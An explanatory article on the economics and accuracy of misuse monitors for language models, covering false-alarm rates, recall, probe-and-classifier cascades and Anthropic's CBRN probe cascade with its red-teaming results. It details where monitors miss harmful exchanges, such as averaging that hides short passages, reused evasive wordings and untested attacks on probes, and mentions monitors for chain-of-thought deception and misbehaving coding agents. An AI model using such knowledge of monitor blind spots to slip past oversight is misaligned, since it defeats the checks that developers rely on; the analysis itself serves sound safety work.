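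It therefore helps to combine monitors that work differently. Cunningham and colleagues compared how different classifiers ranked about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers tried to obtain weapons-related information. The rankings of a probe and a small text classifier agreed less than those of two text classifiers, which suggests that probes and text classifiers use partly different evidence. But the comparison covered only attempted attacks, so the two kinds of monitor could still raise false alarms on the same ordinary requests.

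### Tokens, exchanges, sessions and users

A false positive rate also depends on what the developer counts. A rate of 0.05% per exchange sounds negligible, but a session may contain many exchanges, and a regular user may have hundreds a month. With independent mistakes, the same formula gives the chance of at least one false alarm:

| Unit | Harmless exchanges | Chance of at least one false alarm |
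|---|---|---|
| One exchange | 1 | 0.05% |
| One session | 20 | 1% |
| One user over a month | 600 | 26% |

For a streaming monitor, there is a still smaller unit, the token.

Recall also depends on whether it is measured per exchange or per person. A monitor that catches half of harmful exchanges would catch 99.9% of people who make ten harmful requests, if each request gave it an independent chance. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since someone who finds a wording that gets past the monitor can reuse it. But for decisions about accounts, recall per exchange may understate how well the monitor works, just as the false positive rate per exchange understates how many innocent people it affects.

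Published rates are easy to misread because some count sessions and others count single queries. Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, while Cunningham and colleagues reported that their production system flagged 0.05% of queries. If sessions had 20 exchanges and triggers were independent, 5% of sessions would correspond to about 0.26% of exchanges, roughly five times the rate Cunningham and colleagues reported. This comparison is still loose, because the safeguards covered different subjects and Fable 5's rerouted requests instead of refusing them.

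The interventions are also unevenly distributed, so the rate on some tasks is far above the average of under 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the evaluation company Vals AI tested Fable 5 and let Opus 4.8 answer whatever Fable 5 refused. Counting those refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92% on the company's overall index, but from 93.18% to 55.56% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The safeguards must therefore have stepped in on at least 37% of the GPQA Diamond questions.

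### What a published flag rate reveals

To calculate a false positive rate or recall, a developer has to know which exchanges were harmful. Test sets come with labels that supply this information, but live traffic doesn't. The developer sees only the *flag rate*, the share of all traffic on which the system acts, which mixes real flags with false ones:

$$f = rb + a(1-b)$$

The developer knows $f$ but not $r$, $b$ or $a$, and very different monitors can produce the same $f$. The monitor in the illustration flags about 0.05% of exchanges. A program that ignored the content and flagged one exchange in 2,000 at random would have about the same flag rate, but it would miss 99.95% of harmful exchanges.

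A flag rate limits the false positive rate. If a system flags 0.05% of traffic and nearly all traffic is harmless, it can't be flagging much more than 0.05% of harmless traffic. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused, which could include harmful ones. *Exstill* (2026) restates it as the proportion of harmless queries refused. The two proportions are almost equal for a rare target, but they can differ greatly when harmful requests make up much of what the system flags.

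The flag rate also depends on whose traffic the monitor scores. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of three text-based systems so that each had a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. On production traffic, their refusal rates were between 0.036% and 0.073%. Ordinary customers may send fewer borderline requests than the people in WildChat, or fewer harmful ones, but we can't tell which from the rates alone.

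A falling flag rate is equally ambiguous. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic adjusted its safeguards in September 2026 so that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Users benefit if the safeguards became better at recognising harmless questions. But a higher threshold alone would also reduce interventions, and the safeguards would then miss more harmful requests.

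Error rates from a labelled test set don't establish how often a monitor errs on live traffic if the two differ. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes a monitor that looks for deception in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. On conversations representative of live use, the monitor flagged about 4.8% of replies from the older model o3 and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall at 84% on a separate internal dataset.

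If half of that dataset had been deceptive, these figures would imply a false positive rate of about 20%. The monitor can't have had a rate near that on live traffic, where it flagged only 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's replies. Either far fewer than half of the dataset's conversations were deceptive, or its harmless conversations were unusually hard to tell apart from deceptive ones. In both cases, the 81% precision reflects OpenAI's choice of examples, and precision in live use could be quite different. OpenAI similarly warns that the error rates on its mental health and emotional reliance tests don't represent average traffic, because it made those tests deliberately difficult.

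The direct way to measure precision is to have people review the flags, but companies rarely publish the results. The data company Snowflake did so for a detector that searches the text records of AI agents' work for dangerous activity. Of 610 flagged sessions from inside the company, reviewers confirmed 21, or 3.4%. They judged 2 more to be possible detections and wanted more context for another 26. If all 28 of these were real, precision would be 8%.

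The other 561 sessions were authorised work, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting, that involved the same steps as an attack. Snowflake doesn't present these results as the detector's accuracy in production. The detector selected the sessions, so the count doesn't measure how many cases it missed.

Reviewing flags can't reveal those missed cases. In the illustration, reviewers could check a random sample of flags, find that 1.9% were real, and conclude that the monitor catches about 950 harmful exchanges a day. Those 950 could be 95% of 1,000 harmful exchanges or 10% of 9,500, and the flags would look the same. Distinguishing the two possibilities requires checking the traffic that the monitor passed, where only one exchange in two million is harmful if recall is 95%. In March 2026, OpenAI said that it could not confidently measure false negatives (missed cases)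 on open-ended traffic.

Developers therefore estimate recall from cases they know about. For its system card on GPT-5.5, OpenAI tested a monitor of its internal coding agents on 21 real transcripts that it had labelled severity 3 on a scale from 0 to 4. It ran the monitor ten times on each, and 97.6% of the verdicts were at level 3 or above. On 63 transcripts that OpenAI considered borderline for that level, the figure was 69%. Running the monitor ten times reduces the effect of random variation in its verdicts, but there are still only 21 clear cases, and they may be easier to recognise than the ones nobody has found.

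OpenAI also tested how much the monitor's recall depends on being told what to look for. It removed each example's category of misbehaviour from the monitor's instructions, completely or almost completely, and ran the monitor again. The monitor still rated 95% of the serious cases at level 2 or above, but fewer than half at level 3, where human review mainly begins. OpenAI is developing further stages to pick out unusual cases from the lower levels, which contain many more transcripts.

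## How does a cheap probe feeding an expensive monitor save money, and what does it give up?

A cascade runs a probe on every exchange and a text classifier only on those the probe escalates. If the probe escalates one exchange in twenty, the developer pays roughly a twentieth of what it would cost to run the classifier on every exchange. The cascade gives up some recall, because the classifier never processes a harmful exchange that the probe scores low, even one it would easily have detected.

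### The cost of two stages

Let $c_1$ be the cost of running the probe on one exchange, $c_2$ the cost of running the classifier on one exchange, and $e$ the escalation rate. The average cost per exchange is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2$$

Suppose the probe adds 0.2% to the cost of serving an exchange, the classifier adds 20%, and the probe escalates 5% of exchanges to the classifier. The cascade then adds 0.2% + 0.05 × 20% = 1.2%, about a seventeenth of what the classifier would add if it checked everything. The classifier accounts for 1 percentage point of that 1.2%, so the escalation rate affects the total more than the cost of the probe does. At an escalation rate of 50%, the cascade adds 10.2%.

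When harmful exchanges are rare, the escalation rate depends almost entirely on how often the probe flags harmless ones. In the previous section's illustration, 1,000 of 100 million daily exchanges are harmful. A probe with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% would escalate 950 harmful exchanges and about 5 million harmless ones. If attacks became a hundred times as common, the escalation rate would rise only from 5.0% to 5.1%.

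*StepShield* (2026), which tests monitors for AI agents, reports the same pattern for a cascade that starts with fixed text rules instead of a probe. The rules settled 74.2% of the agents' steps, and a language model judged the rest at 0.03 US cents per step. Monitoring 1,000 steps cost about 8 cents, compared with 30 cents if the language model had judged them all. The saving stayed between 74% and 75% regardless of how often the agents misbehaved.

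A classifier costs more to run if it needs the whole conversation to judge the latest exchange. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* notes that the cost of rereading everything at each turn grows with the square of the number of messages. In a conversation of 20 equally long exchanges, the classifier would process 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 exchanges' worth of text instead of 20. If a probe triggered this rereading at a random 5% of exchanges, the average would fall to 10.5, so checking with full context would cost about half as much as checking every exchange once without it.

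The same formula gives the average delay, but only escalated exchanges wait for the second stage. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for educational assessment in which a small language model passed uncertain decisions to a large one. Across models from three developers, the cost fell by 49% to 81% and the median delay by 61% to 82%. Escalated decisions don't get this speedup, because they have to wait for both models.

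### Why the probe can afford more false alarms

The probe escalates 5 million harmless exchanges each day, and the classifier clears most of them without users noticing. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the 5 million, 50,000 false alarms remain, or 0.05% of traffic.

That 1% applies to escalated exchanges, which are harder to judge than average because they resemble harmful ones. A classifier with a false positive rate of 0.05% on all traffic may have a much higher rate on them. Even so, putting a probe in front of the classifier can't increase the number of users wrongly blocked, because the classifier would have flagged the same harmless exchanges, and perhaps others, if it had checked everything.

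A probe finds more of its targets when it is allowed more false alarms. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, report that their best probe found only 43% of its targets at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 55% for the best text classifier. They consider this too low for a monitor whose false alarms directly affect users. The probe's recall was much higher at a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, where they suggest it could work as a first stage. If the target is rare, a developer who used it this way would still pay to run the classifier on 20% to 40% of inputs.

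### The limit on recall

Let $r_1$ be the probe's recall and $r_{2\mid 1}$ the share of escalated harmful exchanges that the classifier flags. If the system acts only on exchanges that both flag, its recall is

$$R = r_1 \times r_{2\mid 1} \le r_1$$

No improvement to the classifier can raise $R$ above $r_1$. Nor can $R$ exceed $r_2$, the recall that the classifier would have if it checked everything. How far $R$ falls below these limits depends on whether the two monitors miss the same exchanges. If they make their mistakes independently, $r_{2\mid 1}$ equals $r_2$ and the recall is $r_1r_2$. With a classifier that has a recall of 90%, the possibilities are:

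| Recall of the probe | Misses overlap as much as possible | Independent misses | Misses never overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 89.1% | 89% |
| 95% | 90% | 85.5% | 85% |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 80% |
| 70% | 70% | 63% | 60% |

A harmful exchange escapes the cascade if either monitor misses it, but a false alarm gets through only if both monitors flag the same harmless exchange. The ideal classifier would therefore miss the same harmful exchanges as the probe but wrongly flag different harmless ones. The differences that Cunningham and colleagues found between probes and text classifiers are useful if the developer combines their scores, but they can reduce recall if both monitors have to flag an exchange.

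Adding stages lowers recall further. If three monitors in sequence each pass on 95% of the harmful exchanges they receive, the system catches 86%.

A developer can catch some of the exchanges the probe misses by lowering its threshold and paying for more escalations. Sending the classifier a random sample of low-scoring exchanges would show how many the probe misses. The classifier may also catch a missed exchange later, if another exchange in the same conversation triggers an escalation and the classifier rereads the whole conversation.

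### Three ways to use the two scores

The simplest design has one threshold. The system passes everything below it and lets the classifier decide the rest.

Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, $t_0$ and $t_1$, so that the probe decides clear cases at both ends of its range:

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le t_0 \\ \text{the classifier's verdict} & \text{if } t_0 < s < t_1 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge t_1 \end{cases}$$

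Here $s$ is the probe's score. The upper threshold $t_1$ reduces the number of classifier runs and can raise recall above that of the classifier alone, because the probe may catch exchanges that the classifier would clear. But the classifier doesn't check exchanges that score above $t_1$, so it can't correct the probe's false alarms there.

Letting the probe act alone above $t_1$ can be a poor trade when the target is rare. Suppose that in the illustration the probe scores 60% of harmful exchanges and 0.02% of harmless ones above $t_1$. It then acts alone on 600 harmful exchanges and 20,000 harmless ones a day. A classifier that flags 90% of harmful exchanges and 1% of harmless ones would have missed 60 of those 600 and wrongly flagged 200 of the 20,000. Compared with a single threshold, the system catches 60 more harmful exchanges a day but raises 19,800 more false alarms, and it saves only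 0.4% of the classifier's work.

A third design averages the two scores on escalated cases, so the classifier adds to the probe's evidence instead of replacing it. If the probe's score is 0.9 and the classifier's is 0.4, the average is 0.65, and the system flags the exchange at a final threshold of 0.5. It would have passed the exchange on the classifier's score alone. McKenzie and colleagues also tried using only the classifier's score or the higher of the two, and averaging worked most consistently. Averaging requires a reasonably good classifier and scores on comparable scales. When they averaged in scores from Gemma 3 1B, a very small model that they had only prompted, the combination performed much worse than the probe alone.

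McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases nearest the probe's median score to the expensive monitor, assuming the probe was least certain there. Half of their test examples were positive, so the median fell near the boundary between positives and negatives. If one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the median exchange is almost certainly harmless, and a good probe will score nearly all harmful exchanges far above it. Checking only the middle 40% of traffic would then miss most of them. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend this selection rule for deployment.

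### Which exchanges deserve the expensive check

A developer who can afford to check 5% of traffic has to choose which 5%. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, answers this question for a single stage. It uses the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more common a score is among harmful exchanges than among harmless ones:

$$\Lambda(s) = \frac{p(s \mid \text{harmful})}{p(s \mid \text{harmless})}$$

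According to the lemma, of all rules that flag a given share of harmless exchanges, the one that flags the exchanges with the highest likelihood ratios has the highest recall. If a rule flags some exchanges with a ratio of 10 but passes others with a ratio of 100, the developer could replace some of the first group with exchanges from the second, keeping the number of flagged harmless exchanges the same. The newly flagged exchanges would include ten times as many harmful ones as those they replaced.

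Nearly all escalated exchanges are harmless, so limiting escalations is almost the same as limiting false positives. The developer should therefore escalate the highest-scoring exchanges first, as long as higher scores correspond to higher ratios.

With two thresholds, the probe decides the highest scores alone, so the developer also has to consider where a check could change the verdict. This depends on the base rate $b$:

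$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid s)}{P(\text{harmless} \mid s)} = \frac{b}{1-b} \times \Lambda(s)$$

At a base rate of one in 100,000, an exchange with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of being harmful, and even odds require a ratio of about 100,000. Suppose the developer would accept up to 99 false alarms to stop one harmful exchange. Without a classifier, it would flag exchanges with at least a 1% chance of harm, or a ratio of about 1,000. The classifier is most useful near that ratio, where flagging and passing an exchange carry similar expected harm and more evidence can easily change the decision. A typical harmless exchange has a ratio below 1, so the classifier would have to check more than 100,000 exchanges like that to find one harmful one.

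Kramár and colleagues choose their thresholds using labelled examples, without estimating likelihood ratios. They start by sending every example to the classifier. Then, step by step, they use the probe's ranking to label some examples instead, either as harmless from the bottom or as harmful from the top. At each step they choose the end that adds less error per classifier call avoided. Sometimes the error falls, because the probe is right about examples that the classifier gets wrong.

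*Is Escalation Worth It?* (2026) derives a similar condition for cascades of language models in general. At the best setting, the expected gain in accuracy divided by the expected cost of the later stages is the same at every threshold. Otherwise, the developer could improve accuracy by shifting spending towards the threshold with the better return. The paper also compares escalation by score with escalation at random, and finds that the advantage of using scores depends on the later models as well as the first. Escalation gains little if the cases that are difficult for the first model are equally difficult for the next.

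Counting classifier calls ignores prompt length. The long prompts that Kramár and colleagues tested averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and checking one takes at least as much computation as checking 900 prompts of 1,000 tokens. Choosing checks by their benefit per unit of computation would save computation, but the classifier would then check the longest prompts least often.

### Measured savings

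McKenzie and colleagues tested their cascade on high-stakes conversations, a broader category than misuse. In these conversations, a model's output could have serious consequences, as with medical or investment advice. They trained the probes on about 8,000 examples that GPT-4o wrote in four languages and several tones. They removed examples that simple word counts could classify, so that the probes wouldn't just learn to spot particular words.

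The researchers tested on about 6,500 examples from six other datasets, whose subjects included medical records, mental health and software tools. GPT-4o supplied the labels, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed with them. The probes read activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. The researchers made text classifiers by prompting six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and by fine-tuning the four smallest.

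They compared the monitors by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-stakes example scores higher than a randomly chosen low-stakes one. Their main probe reached 0.916 and the prompted Llama-3.3-70B reached 0.929. When a classifier was better than the probe, the cascade typically matched the classifier's AUROC at a third to a half of the cost. For instance, checking 40% of examples with a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B worked as well as checking all of them. The probe needs about a millionth of that classifier's computation, so the formula gives $C \approx 0.4\,c_2$, a 60% saving.

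With the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the cascade almost matched the classifier's performance. A fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B was less accurate than the probe, but the two together did better than either alone. These results may not hold for rare targets, because AUROC includes performance at false positive rates too high for any developer to accept.

The saving also depends on how the classifier works. McKenzie and colleagues assumed that Llama-3.3-70B would process each conversation again. They note that it might cost less to ask the model for a verdict at the end of the original conversation, as Anthropic's self-assessment does. If $c_2$ is already that low, putting a probe in front of the classifier saves little.

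Kramár and colleagues measured a larger saving for cyberattack prompts. Their probe passed prompts with inconclusive scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a relatively cheap Google model, and the two together had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when Flash checked 8% of prompts, or about 3% according to another part of the paper, and it rose when Flash checked more. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more expensive model, gave worse results than Flash for the same money.

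The uncertainty is large enough that the cascade's lead over Flash could be chance. Kramár and colleagues also chose the best thresholds using the test data, which makes the cascade look slightly better than it would with thresholds fixed in advance. More than a third of their test prompts were attacks, so the share of prompts that need a second check could be quite different in live traffic.

### A probe that does more work on hard inputs

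Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, build a cascade inside a single probe. It starts as a linear probe and can add products of two activation values, then of three, four and five:

$$s = b + \sum_i w_i x_i + \sum_{i,j} w_{ij}x_ix_j + \dots$$

Here $b$ is the probe's constant. The products let the probe respond to combinations of values. After each step, the system turns the running total into a score between 0 and 1, and stops if the score is below a limit $\tau$ or above $1-\tau$. With $\tau = 0.1$, a prompt that scores 0.97 after the linear step stops there, while one that scores 0.6 continues to the products of two values. The researchers train the steps one at a time and leave earlier ones unchanged, so the score is usable wherever the system stops.

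On WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, stopping the probe early often gave about the same F1 score as running all five steps, while using on average only slightly more parameters than a linear probe. Across four models, running all five steps raised F1 by only 0.04 to 1.4 points over a linear probe, although accuracy rose by almost 10 percentage points for some kinds of harm, such as requests for private information about individuals.

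Stopping early saves very little money, because even the full probe takes little compute. On Gemma 3 27B, the full probe has about 1.4 million parameters, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe. The full probe runs once per prompt on the average activation, which takes about 2.8 million operations, while the model uses 54 billion for a single token. A developer could easily compute all five steps for every prompt.

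The probes may be more valuable in front of a text classifier, a combination that Oldfield and colleagues suggest but did not test. On ToxicChat, the linear probe wrongly flagged 12.5% of harmless prompts and had 79% recall, while the full probe wrongly flagged 8.0% and had 82% recall. If running the text classifier on a prompt added 20% to the cost of serving it, avoiding those extra false alarms would save about 0.9% of the serving cost. Both false positive rates are high partly because ToxicChat's labels follow different rules from the training data.

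### Setting the thresholds

The developer can set the escalation rate without labels. To escalate 5% of exchanges, the developer runs the probe on recent traffic and sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores. Measuring recall at that threshold requires harmful examples that weren't in the training data. The classifier has its own threshold, which the developer should set using escalated exchanges, since those are the only ones it will receive.

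Kramár and colleagues choose thresholds by minimising a weighted average of error rates on validation data, a labelled set separate from the training and test sets. They weight false alarms on ordinary prompts by 50, missed attacks by 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions by 2. In an earlier version, they weighted missed attacks by only 1. With the earlier weights, the probe design they selected wrongly flagged 0.2% of ordinary prompts instead of 0.7%, but missed 17% of short attacks instead of 9%.

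The test data should also differ from the validation data in ways that live traffic might. Kramár and colleagues used ordinary prompts unrelated to coding for validation and coding prompts for testing, which shows whether a threshold works only on the kind of traffic used to choose it. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* chose its thresholds on the same data it used to measure its savings, and acknowledges that a deployed system would need a separate set.

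### When traffic changes

The escalation rate can change even if the threshold is fixed. McKenzie and colleagues' probe rated a question about collecting a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes, but not when they removed the word "emergency". A new customer with thousands of fire-safety documents could set off many such false alarms. If the escalation rate rose from 5% to 15%, the cascade in the first example would add 3.2% to the cost of serving instead of 1.2%, and the classifier in the illustration would receive 15 million exchanges a day instead of 5 million.

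If the developer has hardware for only 5 million, it can let exchanges wait, skip some checks or raise the threshold. Skipping two thirds of the checks at random would cut recall to a third of its previous value. Raising the threshold is usually better because it drops the lowest-scoring exchanges, but it also drops any harmful ones that score between the old and new thresholds.

The developer could automate this by always escalating the exchanges with the top 5% of recent scores. The cost would then stay constant, but new harmless traffic with high scores could push harmful exchanges out of the top 5%, and the developer would see the fall in recall only in tests with labelled examples. With a fixed threshold, the same traffic would raise the cost instead, which the developer would notice quickly.

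Retraining the probe on the new traffic can reduce its false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues found that as few as 32 labelled examples from a new setting improved their probe significantly. But half of those examples were high-stakes, and sixteen real cases are hard to collect when only one exchange in 100,000 is harmful.

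## What did Anthropic's probe cascade save, and at what price?

Anthropic's probe cascade needs about an eighth of the computation of the company's previous cascade, which used only text classifiers. Both systems look for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The new cascade did not refuse fewer requests than the old one, and the tests were too small to establish that it stops more attacks.

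### Text classifiers that refused too much

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started from a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules for what the model may and may not help with. The rules allow explanations of high-school chemistry, for example, but not instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. The researchers used a language model to generate training examples from the rules, then fine-tuned two text classifiers on these examples, one for the user's input and one that scores the reply token by token.

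In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of paid red-teaming, no participant found an attack that got Anthropic's prototype to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, far too much for a commercial product.

An improved version refused about 1.74%. The 0.38% that Anthropic later used as its baseline comes from a narrower system that covered only chemical weapons. That system refused about 19 more conversations than the unguarded model did, in a sample of 5,000. With so few extra refusals, the true increase could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. The system added 23.7% to the computation needed to serve the model.

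### Reusing the model's own computation

In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues looked for a cheaper method. They studied only prompts, and only requests about biological weapons. They trained probes on a large Claude 3 model and compared them with text classifiers made from smaller models, which cost 0.6% to 25% as much to run as the large one. They ranked the monitors by a version of AUROC restricted to false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%.

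The results depended heavily on how the probe combined tokens. A probe that averaged the activations of the whole prompt did worse than the smallest text classifier, because averaging can hide a short harmful passage. The researchers then kept the training method but scored each token separately, smoothed the scores with a running average and took the highest value. This probe did better than the text classifier that used 2% of the large model's compute, but worse than the one that used 9%.

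They also tried retraining a copy of the model's last layer as a classifier. It performed about as well as a text classifier that cost 25% as much to run as the large model, and retraining more layers did not clearly help. The researchers put the retrained layer's cost at roughly 4% of the large model's, but this figure is only illustrative because they kept the model's architecture confidential.

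Either the retrained layer or the running-average probe, used as a first stage before a full-sized text classifier, reduced computation more than tenfold with little loss of performance. The probe was the better first stage when computation was limited to less than 5% of the large model's.

Nobody had yet attacked these probes directly. The test set included real red-teaming prompts, but the people who wrote them were trying to get past other classifiers. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because they depend on the model the attacker is manipulating.

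### Training a probe for streamed replies

*Constitutional Classifiers++* extends the method to streamed replies, where one false alarm cuts off the rest of the text. Cunningham and colleagues made three choices that help prevent isolated high scores from triggering an alarm.

The first was to use all layers, since probes on fewer layers missed more attacks. This may be because a harmless topic can resemble a harmful one at some layers but not at others. In their test on exchanges from red-teamers, the probe with all layers missed about 1.4% of attacks. Every version's threshold was set so that 0.1% of WildChat was refused, so a better probe missed fewer attacks at the same refusal rate. A developer could instead raise the threshold and use the improvement to reduce false alarms.

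The second was the 16-token average used in training. Much shorter or longer windows let more attacks through. A short window doesn't smooth out isolated spikes, and a long one can dilute a brief harmful passage.

The remaining choice is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe must score every token. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless text about laboratory equipment, and only one goes on to discuss a weapon. Ordinary training labels the opening harmful in one exchange and harmless in the other. The score that minimizes the error is 0.5, which is much too high for harmless text.

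Cunningham and colleagues avoid this with a *softmax-weighted loss*, which gives most of the weight to the tokens that the probe finds most suspicious:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_t w_t\,\ell_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's sum averaged over the 16 tokens ending at token $t$, and $\ell_t$ is the ordinary loss at that token, which grows as the score moves away from the label. The denominator makes the weights add up to 1.

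Take an exchange with only three positions, where the averaged sums are −3, −3 and 2.6. The scores are then about 0.05, 0.05 and 0.93, and the third position receives 99.3% of the weight. The two kinds of loss differ sharply:

| Label of the exchange | Ordinary average loss | Softmax-weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.06 | 0.09 |
| Harmless | 0.92 | 2.65 |

If the exchange is harmful, the ordinary loss penalises the probe for its low scores at the start, before anything harmful had happened. The weighted loss gives those scores almost no weight. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is nearly three times the ordinary one, because the high score at the end would have cut off a legitimate reply.

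Using either the averaging or the weighting let fewer attacks through than using neither, and using both worked best. The weighted loss also did better than two alternatives based on the highest score so far, one of which Sharma and colleagues had used for their text classifier.

The finished probe stopped more attacks than a very small text classifier and almost as many as one built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. As in the 2025 study, the attackers had not targeted the probe itself.

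Cunningham and colleagues ran the guarded model repeatedly to train the probes because they found that saving and loading activations took longer than recomputing them. They could, however, train several probes at once on the same activations.

### One month on Claude Sonnet 4.5

The complete system pairs the probe with a text classifier made from Haiku 4.5. For escalated exchanges, it combines the two monitors' sums before the sigmoid turns them into scores:

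$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Combining sums gives a monitor more influence when its sum is far from zero. If the probe's sum is 2.6 and the classifier's is −1, the final score is 0.73. If the classifier's sum is instead −4, a much stronger indication that the exchange is harmless, the final score falls to 0.41.

In tests on the red-teamers' exchanges, this kind of combination missed fewer attacks than the probe or the classifier alone, and fewer than a pair of text classifiers. The researchers used the test data to choose the best weights for each pair, which slightly favours the combinations, but equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

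During the month of shadow deployment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the whole system flagged 0.05%, so about one escalated exchange in 110 ended in a flag. At those rates, a service with 100 million exchanges a day would run 5.5 million classifier checks and issue 50,000 refusals daily.

Cunningham and colleagues compare this system with three earlier ones. They count an attack as a serious vulnerability if it gets answers to more than five of eight test questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

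| System | Relative computation | Serious vulnerabilities found | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.01871 | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 | 0.050% |

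### Where the eightfold saving comes from

The cost formula from the previous section, $C = c_1 + e\,c_2$, reproduces the saving. In the cascade of two text classifiers, the first costs about a third as much as the second and escalates about 10% of traffic to it. If the second classifier costs 1 per exchange, the cascade costs 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The first classifier accounts for 77% of this, the same share Cunningham and colleagues report.

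A probe uses almost no compute, so with an escalation rate of 5.5% the new cascade's relative compute is about 0.055, or 7.9 times less than the old cascade's. Replacing the first text classifier with a probe would have reduced compute by a factor of 4.3 if the escalation rate had stayed at 10%. The lower escalation rate accounts for the remaining factor of 1.8.

The compute saving compared with the single exchange classifier is larger, about 43-fold, but not all of it comes from the probe. Anthropic also switched to a newer classifier and improved the software that runs it. The figures for the two cascades imply that running the new classifier on all traffic would take about 64 units of compute on the table's scale, compared with 150 for the old one, a 2.3-fold reduction. Cunningham and colleagues put the reduction from the new classifier at threefold, so their rounded figures aren't exactly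 consistent.

In a separate test on stored CBRN exchanges, the probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than the classifier alone and used a hundredth of the computation. The saving was smaller on live traffic, where the cascade escalates 5.5% of traffic and uses about an eighteenth of the computation needed to run the same classifier on everything.

In its announcement, Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1% to the computation of serving Claude Opus 4.0. This is plausible, since 3.5% of the first generation's 23.7% overhead is about 0.8%. But the shadow deployment was on Sonnet 4.5, where the same checks would probably add a larger percentage because Sonnet models take less computation to serve.

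### Fewer refusals than which system?

Anthropic describes the refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original classifiers, based on the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues measured. The drop is only 32% from the 0.073% in the table, which also belongs to a system with separate input and output classifiers.

The two figures for the older design come from different set-ups. Sharma and colleagues counted extra refusals in a sample of conversations, while Cunningham and colleagues report the share of queries refused. The thresholds also differed. Sharma and colleagues allowed up to 0.5% more refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations and a false positive rate of up to 5% on single-turn ones, while Cunningham and colleagues set their own version to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. Much of the difference between 0.38% and 0.073% may therefore come from stricter thresholds, not from a probe.

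The probe cascade refused 0.050% of traffic, compared with 0.036% for the cascade of two text classifiers. That is 14,000 more refusals per 100 million exchanges. The comparison is imperfect because the systems guarded different models at different times. Cunningham and colleagues also give two measurement periods for the refusal rates, a month in the main text and the first week after deployment in the appendix. But the figures don't show that adding a probe reduced refusals.

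Scientists may also get a disproportionate share of the refusals, because the probe tends to flag harmless scientific questions. The second-stage classifier can clear many of these questions, but the probe still contributes 55% of the final sum.

### How strong is the evidence on attacks?

The probe cascade had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but that rate is based on one discovery in about 198,000 attempts. If discoveries occur independently, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand attempts. This range includes the rates of all three earlier systems.

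If the probe cascade were exactly as vulnerable as the cascade of two text classifiers, red-teamers would find an average of 1.7 serious vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and about half the time they would find one or none. The red-teaming result is therefore good evidence that the probe cascade, which uses much less compute, was not dramatically weaker, but poor evidence that it was stronger.

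The number of attempts is also an uneven measure, because one person may submit hundreds of small variations on the same idea. The red-teaming programme changed before Anthropic tested the two cascades. Participants received sample questions and grading criteria, four of the eight target questions were new, and attacks that worked on more questions earned larger rewards. These changes probably made the later tests harder for the defence, but they make the results less comparable with those of the first two systems.

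No participant found an attack on the probe cascade that worked for all eight questions, despite an estimated 1,736 hours of effort. Participants also found no such attack on the cascade of text classifiers, but experts outside the programme later found some, using automated tools and considerable effort. The bounty programme therefore doesn't show how the probe cascade would perform against similarly equipped attackers.

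Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool because an attacker can influence the model's output more easily than its internal activations. But Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that probes might be weaker under direct attack. The red-teaming can't show which view is right, because participants attacked the probe and the classifier together.

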